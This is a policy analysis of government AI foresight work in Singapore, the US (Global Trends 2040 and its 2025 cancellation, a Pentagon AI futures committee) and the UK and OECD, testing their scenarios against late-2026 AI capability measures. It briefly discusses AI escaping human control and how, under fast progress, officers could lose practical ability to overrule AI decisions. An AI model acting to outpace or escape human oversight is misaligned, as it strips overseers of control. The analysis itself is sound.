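4. **Stress-test the options.** The table shows how each might do.

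| Scenario in 2035 | Rent from abroad | Run open models at home | Pay for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI, open access | Best service | Good service, somewhat behind | Best service at a higher price |
| Capable AI, access cut off | Letters go unanswered | Good service, somewhat behind | Short disruption |
| Limited AI, open access | Cheap and adequate | Adequate | Mostly wasted money |
| Limited AI, access cut off | Backlog while staff take over | Adequate | Short disruption |

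The team then asks who gains or loses from each option and which trade-offs the authority would accept. Finally, it chooses warning signs to watch, such as new American export rules.

The access axis determines whether renting fails, since it fails whenever foreign suppliers withdraw, and the capability axis determines how bad the failure is. The authority still employs people who can answer letters if AI is limited, but those people have probably left if AI is very capable. The handbook lets each team choose its axes, and a team that used public trust as its second axis would have missed this. Whether a Singaporean exercise considers AI capability at all therefore depends on who is on the team.

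### An exercise with chatbots

In 2025 the Civil Service College, which trains Singapore's officials, ran an AI exercise called "Preposterous Futures" to get its senior managers and specialists to consider how AI might affect the college itself. The organisers worked with colleagues to choose five strategic questions about AI, then used them to develop four futures. Each future exaggerated one use of AI until it upset familiar expectations. The uses included highly personalised learning, extreme measurement of people's skills, and AI as the keeper of public memory.

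The organisers described every future under the same three headings of work, workplace and workforce. They added fictional characters with different attitudes, and built chatbots that answered questions as if from inside each future. A manager could ask what a trainer does all day in that future and then follow up on the answer. Participants could also use the characters to raise ideas they might not have put forward as their own.

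The Centre for Strategic Futures says it drew three lessons from the exercise, all about method: exaggeration helps people drop old assumptions, characters make abstract ideas concrete, and chatbots work as a way to present scenarios. The Centre mentions no course that the college changed as a result. The label "preposterous" may have made some of these futures too easy to dismiss. Britain's GO-Science had already listed teaching tailored to each pupil among the ordinary benefits AI might bring by 2030.

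### What CSF has published on AI

The best-known products of the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) are decks of cards for workshops. Its *ESI Project 2.0* (August 2013) covered 48 emerging issues. The Strategy Group's *Driving Forces Cards 2035* (December 2016) included a card on "Human Substitution". On it, CSF described technologies that take over human jobs because they are physically, mentally or socially superior. Its examples were self-driving vehicles, algorithms that could replace lawyers, and AI friends and romantic partners. Under "What we know", CSF included a bold claim for 2016, that AI such as IBM's Watson could match or beat doctors at diagnosis.

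The same card presents automation partly as good news, because it could ease Singapore's shortages of land and labour. By 2035, one in four Singaporeans will be 65 or older, according to another card. A country short of workers has more reason to welcome machines that replace them than one with high unemployment. CSF left open whether AI would push people into better jobs or replace them entirely, and whether unions and governments would resist. On a third card, it asked whether Singapore would have enough home-grown technical talent to attract digital companies.

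A short passage in the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Foresight 2017* (2017) lists AI, robotics and 3D printing as technologies that were upending the economy.

In 2021 CSF worked out 17 driving forces for 2040. The deck also has five wildcards, surprising events that would change everything, according to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Driving Forces Cards* (2022). Parkash (2022), in *A World Reaching Inflection Point*, drew five themes from the forces for the Centre for Strategic Futures. AI comes up in several of them:

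- **Relationships:** People may form personal bonds with AI characters online, and some, for religious or other reasons, may struggle with the idea that an AI could be a person.
- **Dependence:** Four American companies controlled 67% of the world's cloud infrastructure, on which many governments run.
- **Work:** New technology no longer seemed to raise living standards fairly, because workers had lost bargaining power to the owners of capital. Some people were calling for taxes on robots or a universal basic income.
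- **Energy:** The computing power used to train the largest AI models had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

Parkash used the last figure to show that AI has a growing environmental cost. In its scenarios, the OECD later treated growth in computing power as a reason to expect more capable systems. CSF therefore already had one of the clearest signs of rapid AI progress in 2021, but in this article it considered only what that growth meant for the climate.

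CSF's 2026 handbook has a short chapter on AI. In it, CSF recommends that foresight staff use AI to summarise, explain unfamiliar subjects, attack weak arguments and suggest strange possibilities. It warns that careless use can erode people's skills and that AI cannot supply an organisation's values. CSF also tells readers to study AI as a subject in its own right and concedes that the chapter may soon be out of date.

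CSF gives little space to advanced AI in this work. In 2016 it imagined machines superior to people, in 2021 it imagined AI personhood, and in 2026 it allowed that AI might one day construct a value system. But it attached no dates to these ideas and did not discuss AI that escapes human control, which Britain's scenarios cover at length.

### Three scenarios from the digital ministry

The fullest public AI scenarios for Singapore came from Liana Tang of the Smart Nation Strategy Office, part of the ministry responsible for digital policy. ETHOS, the Civil Service College's journal, published them in January 2025 as *AI, Technology & Singapore*.

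In "People Interrupted", lawyers, brokers and management consultants lose their jobs or much of their pay to AI by 2025. Parents move their children to cheaper preschools. The government struggles to design relief because employers hide how many jobs they have cut, and retraining courses cannot keep up with the technology. Graduates of many subjects do well if they can handle both AI tools and people.

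"Zero Trust" describes an internet full of convincing fakes. After a deepfake kidnapping scam leads to a child's death, academics and former technology bosses propose a protected network that admits only accredited banks, news outlets and shops. By 2027 every new smartphone in Singapore uses it by default. Even so, a false report sets off a run on a major bank.

In "Tribal World", American and Chinese technology split. Singapore attracts AI start-ups at first, but many leave for bigger markets. Cloud companies then restrict service to countries that have not chosen a side, which affects large businesses and the government. Upgrades to two smart towns fall years behind.

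Tang built these stories around jobs, information and great-power rivalry, but did not vary how capable AI becomes. This is a particular limitation for "People Interrupted". If AI can draft contracts but cannot advise clients, displaced lawyers might need a year of income support and a course in a related profession. If AI can do most office work, that course would prepare them for another job that AI could soon do.

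### What the public cannot see

Singapore's government has written National Scenarios for more than 20 years. The Centre for Strategic Futures' *Conversations for the Future* marks the 20th anniversary of their launch within the government. The full scenarios seem to be largely unpublished. According to *National Scenarios 2035*, a page in an online design portfolio, a set of cards distils topics from the 2035 scenarios.

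The deck of prompt cards available to the public may come from a much larger exercise. The cards are a poor guide to official opinion, since they carry a notice that they do not necessarily reflect the views of CSF or the government. The national scenarios may well describe several levels of AI capability, but outsiders have no way to check.

### Evidence of influence

The Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF) writes in the handbook that futures projects feed into long-term masterplans and policy reviews, and that officials use scenarios to check whether current strategies still make sense. This is a general claim by CSF about its own work, and the handbook does not support it with an example of a decision about AI.

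The clearest traceable effect of the foresight work is small. The digital ministry's foresight staff help produce *CTRL+ALT+FUTURE*, a fortnightly newsletter on new technology that takes a few hours per issue. After one issue profiled LionGuard, a content moderation tool from the government's technology agency, the tool's developers were invited to present it to a senior leader in the ministry. It is unclear whether the resulting meeting led to anything else.

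The college's senior managers, who had the power to act, took part in "Preposterous Futures", but there is no public record of what they did afterwards. The link between CSF's work and the country's main AI policy is weaker still. Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem*, write that the second National AI Strategy, launched in 2023, replaced separate pilot projects with a plan for the whole system. CSF favours this whole-system approach, but a government that plans centrally might have written such a strategy without any scenarios, so it is unclear whether CSF's work contributed.

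### Objections and CSF's likely reply

Much of CSF's public work on AI consists of open questions, which cannot turn out wrong. The 2016 card covers both the possibility that AI lifts workers into better jobs and the possibility that it replaces them, so a manpower ministry could not use it to decide how many training places to fund. Britain's capability trajectories, by contrast, can turn out wrong because they include markers that anyone can check in 2030.

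CSF would probably answer that the cards are meant to start conversations and that it has always denied making predictions. It also warns in the handbook against paying too much attention to technology. Its example is *The Jetsons*, a cartoon whose makers imagined robots and holograms but gave the main female character few interests beyond family and fashion. This is a fair point for a small state, which has little influence over how capable AI becomes but a lot over who gets retrained. But officials cannot judge the social effects without assuming something about what AI can do, as the case of the displaced lawyers shows.

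Another weakness is speed, since CSF renews its driving forces only every three to five years and the 2040 set predates ChatGPT. This criticism is easier to answer, because Singapore also has faster products. *CTRL+ALT+FUTURE* published an issue on open-source software within days of the January 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-source model.

Tang's scenarios suggest that officials this close to the prime minister can still describe embarrassing futures, at least for the digital ministry. In "People Interrupted", the opposition gains members, trust in the government falls to a record low, and the public resents civil servants for their secure jobs.

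The lack of evidence that foresight changes decisions is harder to excuse. The handbook suggests judging a project by whether people share it, become curious or grow more confident, which measures how the audience received the work. CSF argues that the impact of foresight is not always immediate or measurable, and that its staff can "cajole but not force" their audience. Yet its checklist tells every team to write down, before it starts, which decisions the project should inform. CSF could publish a few of those decisions and their outcomes while keeping the national scenarios private.

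## What did US intelligence scenarios say about AI, and why did they end?

The United States published its national scenarios in full, in the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends* series, whereas Singapore keeps most of its own private. The last edition, from 2021, described five possible worlds in 2040 but did not consider different levels of AI capability. In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, cancelled the next edition and abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the series.

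### The Council and its long-range reports

Most of the Council's work concerns current threats. Its national intelligence officers are the government's most senior experts on a region or subject, and they combine the views of many agencies into a single assessment, as Griffin explains in *Estimating the estimators*. An assessment can be a one-page paper on an urgent question about the war in Ukraine or a months-long study of an adversary's nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The Council issues these classified assessments to policymakers.

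According to the National Intelligence Council's *Foreword* to the 2021 edition, the long-range *Global Trends* reports were public and gave only the Council's own view, so the agencies did not have to agree on them. The Strategic Futures Group consulted academics, business leaders in Asia, civil society groups in Africa and high school students in Washington. It timed the reports for the start of a presidential term, when new officials write their national security strategy.

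The 2017 edition, prepared for the first Trump administration, covered the risk of a global pandemic and the economic disruption it could cause, according to ASIS International's *Intelligence Council Predicts Future Tensions Exacerbated by Climate Change, Technology, and Distrust*. After COVID-19, the National Intelligence Council conceded in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that it had foreseen such a disease but had not grasped how disruptive it could be.

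### AI in *Global Trends 2040*

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) has more than 140 pages, and its main passage on AI takes up two of them. That passage is in the Technology chapter, which also covers biotechnology, new materials, connected devices and space.

The Council expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, with better healthcare, safer transport, personalised education and larger harvests. It thought that AI would transform almost all industries, creating some kinds of work and eliminating others, and that many people would work in teams with machines. Countries that built AI into their armed forces would gain strong advantages, but the risk of unintended escalation would rise. Authoritarian governments would probably use the growing supply of data to monitor their populations.

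The Council was much vaguer about human-level AI. Its chart of machine intelligence from 1970 to 2060 shows narrow systems, such as spam filters and facial recognition, that each perform one task. The chart also includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". The Council mentioned "runaway AI" once, without explaining how it might happen, in a list of unlikely global catastrophes that also included engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

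Elsewhere in the chapter, the Council cited estimates that the world would have 64 billion connected devices by 2025, up from 10 billion in 2018, and that biotechnology could affect 20% of global economic activity by 2040. It gave no such figure for AI, and no milestone that a reader in 2030 could use to judge whether progress had been fast or slow.

The report's structure helps explain this. The Council first described four "structural forces": demographics, the environment, economics and technology. It chose them partly because it could project them with "a reasonable degree of confidence". It then identified the main uncertainties and built its scenarios from those. AI was therefore part of the background to all five scenarios, along with ageing populations and rising temperatures. Britain, by contrast, made AI capability one of its critical uncertainties in 2023.

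Technology did not really belong among the predictable forces. In the same chapter, the Council warned that technological timelines were uncertain and breakthroughs hard to anticipate. It also called the arrival of AGI unclear, so it had good reason to write one scenario in which AGI arrives by 2040 and another in which it does not.

### Technology in the five scenarios

The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* says three questions shaped the scenarios: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise. None of these questions is about AI. The Council did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. The forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock had criticised earlier editions for rarely stating how likely their claims were.

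In *Renaissance of Democracies*, the US leads a revival of open societies while repression holds back China and Russia. In *A World Adrift*, rich democracies suffer from slow growth and political deadlock, and China dominates Asia but does not want to lead the world. In *Competitive Coexistence*, the US and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technological dominance. In *Separate Silos*, globalisation breaks down and countries retreat into economic and security blocs. In *Tragedy and Mobilization*, the European Union and China lead a coalition against climate change and poverty after a global famine in the early 2030s.

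| Scenario | Technology | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Rapid advances raise incomes around the world | The US and its allies lead in AI and several other technologies by the mid-2030s |
| A World Adrift | Research budgets suffer, and technology does not solve global problems | No mention |
| Competitive Coexistence | Innovation makes global problems manageable for rich countries, at least for a while | No mention |
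| Separate Silos | Innovation withers because countries cannot attract foreign talent or collaborate | AI helps make some blocs economically viable |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | States and companies invest in technology for food, climate and health | No mention |

The scenarios differ in how fast technology advances and who leads. But the two that mention AI list it with technologies such as 3D printing, and neither describes what AI can do. Suppose the State Department had used the scenarios in 2021 to decide how many Mandarin interpreters to train for the 2030s. They would have helped it think about how often American and Chinese diplomats might meet, but not about whether software could interpret reliably enough to replace people.

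In the Council's defence, it had to cover the whole world in five short scenarios, which it published more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The British and OECD teams wrote their AI scenarios later and had only one technology to cover. Still, the Council could have added a sixth scenario or a set of variants to explore the question it had marked as unclear on its chart.

### The closure in 2025

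The Strategic Futures Group was preparing the next edition when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In May, Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had directed the group when it published *Global Trends 2040*.

The dismissals followed a dispute about Venezuela, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims*. In an assessment dated 7 April, the Council had found that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua's operations in the US. Trump had claimed the opposite to justify deporting alleged gang members without the usual legal process. That month, Gabbard's chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president, according to New York Times reporting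 cited by Axios. The government released the assessment in early May after a freedom of information request, and Gabbard dismissed the two officials within days.

Gabbard's deputy chief of staff called the dismissed officials "Biden holdovers" who had politicised intelligence. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Gabbard was purging officials over a politically inconvenient report. Neither side linked the dismissals to *Global Trends*. Gabbard also announced that the Council would move from CIA headquarters to her own office's headquarters, and a new internal group began to review sensitive assessments, according to the law and security website Just Security.

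On 20 August 2025, Gabbard's office, ODNI, announced a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0" (ODNI, 2025). The reorganisation abolished the Strategic Futures Group and cancelled the draft report. The office had nearly 2,000 employees in February and expected to keep about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff*.

Saving money does not seem to have been the main reason for closing the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* estimates yearly savings for several other units, from $7 million for a centre on foreign influence to $40 million for the National Intelligence University, but gives no figure for this group.

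### Two accounts of the cancelled report

ODNI gave three reasons in the fact sheet. It said that the group had neglected its purpose, that the draft violated professional standards of analysis, and that members of a "deep state" had used the group to push a partisan agenda that ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities.

The first reason is hard to accept, because the group existed mainly to write *Global Trends* and had drafted the new edition on schedule. ODNI's real objection must have been to the content, but it did not quote the draft or identify a standard that the draft had broken. A conflict with the president's priorities does not prove that analysts were partisan. For example, an accurate estimate of future flood damage could be awkward for a president who wants more oil drilling. The draft could still have been slanted in its choice of topics, even if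 every sentence was accurate, and outsiders cannot rule that out without reading it.

Former officials told the New York Times that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, denied that the series had ever had a political agenda. He called the attack on its staff's professionalism "offensive and wrong" and warned that the US might be less prepared for threats such as climate change.

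Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer, argued in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that the accusations would sound "nonsensical" to anyone who knew the earlier reports. He wrote that those reports looked so far ahead that they were more detached from current policy disputes than almost anything else the intelligence agencies produced, and that they identified problems but left the solutions to policymakers. The 2021 edition supports the last point, since the Council stated in its foreword that it did not advocate policies. But Pillar's argument is based on earlier editions, so it cannot show what was in the 2025 draft. He and Sullivan were also not neutral, since Pillar had belonged to the Council and the group had done much of its work on the draft while Sullivan was in the White House.

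The timing of the series made such a dispute likely. To publish early in a president's term, the group had to do months of research under the previous president, so a new administration could receive a public report it had not asked for and might dislike. The 2021 edition came out in March, two months after Biden took office, so the group must have done most of the work during Trump's first term. That makes it harder to see the group as serving one party. In 2025, however, Gabbard could end the series through an internal reorganisation, so the group had little protection once she objected.

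It is unclear what the draft said about AI. ODNI did not mention AI in its criticism, and the former officials focused on climate change. The report would have been the first in the series since ChatGPT's release, so it might have treated advanced AI very differently from the 2021 edition.

### What remained in 2026

The Council still exists and covers AI, but it no longer looks as far ahead. It worked with the intelligence agencies on ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which came out in March and deals mainly with the coming year. The assessment has a separate section on AI, and ODNI wrote that it expected AI and quantum computing to significantly affect national security.

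A one-year view is useful for questions such as which criminal groups already use AI to break into banks, but much less so for a navy deciding how many sailors it will need for a submarine designed to serve until the 2060s. Gabbard's reorganisation also shortened the outlook of IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency. She told it to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never prove relevant.

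The Council then lost more of its experienced staff. Gabbard resigned in May 2026, and Bill Pulte, the acting director, made further cuts. William Ruger, the official responsible for the Council, left in June, and several of its senior staff went with him, according to Griffin. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as Gabbard's successor in July.

In October, Clayton also took charge of AI policy at the White House, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Intelligence analysts could now easily get long-range analysis of AI to the official in charge of AI policy, but they would be working for someone with policies of his own to defend. No American office seems to have taken over the Strategic Futures Group's public, 20-year reports.

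### The Pentagon's AI futures committee

The closest thing to a successor to *Global Trends* on AI is a committee of senior defence officials. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create it. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar body in the US Senate's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025) bill on 31 July 2025, three weeks before Gabbard abolished the Strategic Futures Group, so Congress did not conceive the committee as a replacement.

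The committee's mandate covers much of what *Global Trends 2040* left out. Congress told it to analyse how AI models, chips and other technologies might develop towards AGI, and what America's adversaries might do with them. The committee must also write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, estimate the money and staff they would require, and propose defences against hostile AI. The law requires this analysis across "multiple time horizons", meaning periods of years, not METR's measure of task length.

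Unlike the Strategic Futures Group, which could only inform decision-makers, this committee is made up of them. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the Pentagon's chief financial officer. If they conclude that the army needs more computing power, they can put it in the next budget request. But they also have large organisations to run, and Congress did not give the committee its own staff or budget in the section of law that created it.

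Lawfare, a national security law publication, describes one of the committee's tasks as forecasting AI development. The law is worded more loosely and would also let the committee rely on others' forecasts. It doesn't require scenarios either, so a single expected path to AGI would satisfy it.

Planning only for slow progress could be a serious weakness in the committee's work on human control, because the committee could approve a form of oversight that fails if progress accelerates. Congress asked it to assess whether commanders will be able to override AI. If progress slows, an officer may have an hour to check a supply plan drafted by software. If progress accelerates, AI may make thousands of linked decisions before anyone has read the first one, and the officer may have the right to overrule it but little practical ability to do so.

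The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. If the Pentagon met that deadline, the committee should have met at least twice by December 2026. There is no public sign that it has met or reported, though the law does not require it to announce its meetings. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027, so it can become a lasting foresight unit only if Congress extends the mandate.

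The law gives a committee seat to the head of the Pentagon's AI office, which has become less open. It became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two leaders. If the committee adopts the official term in its January report, readers will have to work out whether each mention refers to superintelligence in the researchers' sense or to ordinary software, such as a program that schedules truck repairs.

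## Have the scenarios kept up with AI progress?

The OECD and British scenarios, unlike the American ones, contain AI milestones that anyone can check, and AI had passed the lowest of them before the OECD published it in February 2026. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI in mid-2030 has a time horizon of about four hours on software tasks. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and the Government Office for Science gives a horizon of 12 hours for February 2026. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

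The table compares the testable markers with AI in late 2026. The EU institutions, Singapore and the US published none precise enough to include.

| Scenario | Marker | Late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK 2023, "AI Disappoints" | AI struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030 | Completes long coding tasks, weak at open-ended work | Overtaken in coding |
| OECD, Progress Stalls | Software tasks of 4 hours in mid-2030 | Up to 27 hours | Passed in December 2025 |
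| OECD, Progress Slows | 2 days, or 48 to 72 hours | Up to 27 hours | About one doubling away |
| OECD, Progress Continues | 24 days, or about 585 hours | Up to 27 hours | Four to five doublings away |
| UK 2026, Trajectory 1 | Days of work in fields such as coding | 27 hours, more than three working days | Reached at 50% success |
| UK 2026, Trajectory 2 | A month of work, about 160 hours, or longer | Up to 27 hours | Two to three doublings away |
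| UK 2026, Trajectory 3 | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Below the standard of ordinary staff in some office work | Not reached |
| Centre for Future Generations | AI makes AI research at least three times faster | About 1.7 times at one company | Not reached |

At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach 160 hours in August 2027 and 585 hours in spring 2028. At the seven-month pace that both teams cited, the dates would be May 2028 and mid-2029. All four dates fall before mid-2030, so on software tasks, the scenarios in which current trends continue now describe slower progress than current trends. However, the British marker also requires reliability and covers more than software.

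### How far to trust the hours

The 12-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so comparing them doesn't give a valid growth rate. The comparison would give 1.17 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months. That might look like a slowdown, because at one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours would have become about 68.

The November figure comes from newer and harder tasks, which METR adopted because models were finishing nearly all of the old ones. METR (2026) had already expanded the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

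Even the January revision changed some results substantially, raising GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. If Hobbs and colleagues had started from the higher figure, their rule of doubling the best horizon at the time would have put the Progress Stalls plateau at about seven hours, and AI would still have passed it by February.

The error ranges are wide as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate. The lower bound is above the OECD's four hours but below the seven hours from the alternative calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the November figure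 were off by that much, the true horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

The doubling time was much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's stronger human testers may have attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

The recent doublings also represent more progress than some earlier ones. Fithian found that doublings were easier below 30 minutes, and by 2025 the best models had passed that point. The British report measures growth from 4 minutes, so some of the increase it describes was in the easier range.

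### Mathematics and the slowest British trajectory

In Trajectory 1, the slowest of the Government Office for Science's three trajectories, AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation by 2030. In Trajectory 2, the middle one, AI "far" outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and mathematics. An official comparing the two lists would take superhuman mathematics as a sign of Trajectory 2.

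Those signs appeared within about five months of publication. In October 2026, AI at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver sets many switches to true or false. Each condition names three switch settings, at least one of which must hold. Researchers had assumed that the solving time grows exponentially with the number of switches, and had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof. In November, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859.

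The office can partly defend Trajectory 1. It introduces both lists with "such as", and its glossary counts parts of mathematics among the verifiable domains, so it never ruled out superhuman mathematics. Progress slows only after 2028 in the two scenarios that use this trajectory, so events in 2026 cannot refute that slowdown.

But the late slowdown makes the problem worse, because if AI keeps improving for two more years, the AI of 2030 must be at least as good at mathematics as the AI of 2026. Trajectory 1 also describes AI as limited at producing novel insights, which is hard to reconcile with a refutation that overturned a basic assumption of computer science. The office could keep the slow trajectory by applying that limit only to fields where computers can't check new ideas.

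The autumn's results don't fully match Trajectory 2 either. Its marker for insight refers to major advances in fields such as biotechnology, materials science and energy, where a promising idea still has to pass months of experiments. The OECD's lowest scenario, in which AI in 2030 can do "some university level mathematics" and has a time horizon of three hours on hard problems, matches the results less well than either British trajectory does.

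### Work without an answer key

AI looks much more like Trajectory 1 on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None of the six, including the two at the top of the institute's index of general capability, met the standard it sets for its employees.

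Models are also weak at judging research. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the standard error is about five percentage points, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

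METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to score philosophical arguments. The models did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, AI-designed evaluations were still not useful to METR's staff, but they had improved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

The widest gap appears in data from inside the AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the tasks that employees of OpenAI and Google give to AI with what the METR trend would lead one to expect. Naam's reconstruction of that trend puts the best AI of 1 September at 26.7 hours with 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons therefore come to

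26.7 × 60 / 133 ≈ 12 minutes and 26.7 × 60 / 177 ≈ 9 minutes

The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR, so the ratios are less certain than the figures in minutes. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, while test designers usually remove such tasks. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Engineers' requests often depend on old conversations and unwritten team habits, which METR's tasks leave out.

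*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Evidence on the speed of progress is consistent with this. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the acceleration might not be general.

### Which trajectory fits

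The markers for AI research suggest faster progress than those for office work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR did not see the strong diminishing returns that Trajectory 2 assumes. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic had it redact part of the evidence.

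The evidence best fits Trajectory 2 on pace and Trajectory 1 on open-ended work. None of the three British trajectories combines the two, because in each one AI improves at checkable and open-ended work together. The OECD came closer with "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variant of Progress Stalls in which coding and theorem proving advance but the gains do not carry over to other work. This variant matches the uneven progress, but its AI tools are too limited, since they cannot link tasks together to reach a larger goal. The same variant of Progress Continues would describe late 2026 fairly well, but neither organisation has written one.

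The missing combination would matter to a public research council, for example, because the same AI system might give it a correct algebra proof and a poor ranking of grant applications. On the evidence of 2026, the council would be wrong to keep funding mathematics as though AI were only an assistant, which it might do if it planned for Trajectory 1. It would also be wrong to let software rank the applications, which it might do if it planned for Trajectory 2.

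### The cost of waiting 30 months

About 30 months separate the cover date of the first British report from the publication of the second. If horizons double every *d* months, they grow over *m* months by a factor of

2^(*m*/*d*)

| Months between revisions | Growth at a 7-month doubling | Growth at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 30 | 20-fold | 320-fold |

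Suppose a tax ministry plans its software staffing when AI can do one-hour tasks. By the next revision, AI could do tasks that take two and a half working days at the slower pace of progress, or two months at the faster one. The actual length of tasks AI could do rose 180-fold in 23 months, from 4 minutes to 12 hours.

A horizon 320 times longer does not make AI 320 times more useful. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and spent eight hours speeding up a program for training AI. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, the model behind the 12-hour estimate. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up on a task whose result can be measured by timing the program. The gain may well be smaller on messier work.

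Slow revision also affects some scenarios more than others. Those that assume little AI progress go out of date first, while those that assume the most, such as Take-Off in the British set, stay ahead of events for years. A department that works with an old set is therefore left without usable scenarios for the futures in which AI matters least, and it may not notice the gap.

### Possible remedies

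Foresight units could publish a short list of indicators and report on them regularly. The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching, but leaves each team to work out the answer. A shared list would save work and make it harder to ignore a marker that AI has passed. It would need several kinds of evidence, since a single test soon stops being useful and is expensive to replace. For example, timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of work.

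Updates can also come too fast. METR released its Anthropic study on 5 November. Five days later, all the forecasters in Lifland and colleagues' group thought AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even the member who expected the fastest progress had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group warned that it might have made errors in its haste.

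Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but in March called that forecast much too conservative. The November figure was 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks are new, but the January forecast may have been more accurate than the March correction.

A ministry couldn't finish a plan if it started rewriting after each of these announcements. The office could instead revise its capability annex twice a year and its narratives every two or three years. The annex has only a few paragraphs per trajectory, and the horizon would double or triple in the six months between versions.

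A different kind of remedy is to use markers based on outcomes, as the British office already does. It chose to describe what AI can achieve by 2030 rather than track individual models, because details about models date quickly. Whether AI retains skills it learns on the job is a good marker, since it will mean the same thing in 2030 whatever tests are then in use. The trouble with mathematics shows that outcomes can date too. It would help to define the slow scenarios by the pace of progress instead of the level of capability. The OECD could define a stall as a period in which horizons take more than two years to double. That definition would still have been usable after 2026, because a stall could begin in 2027.

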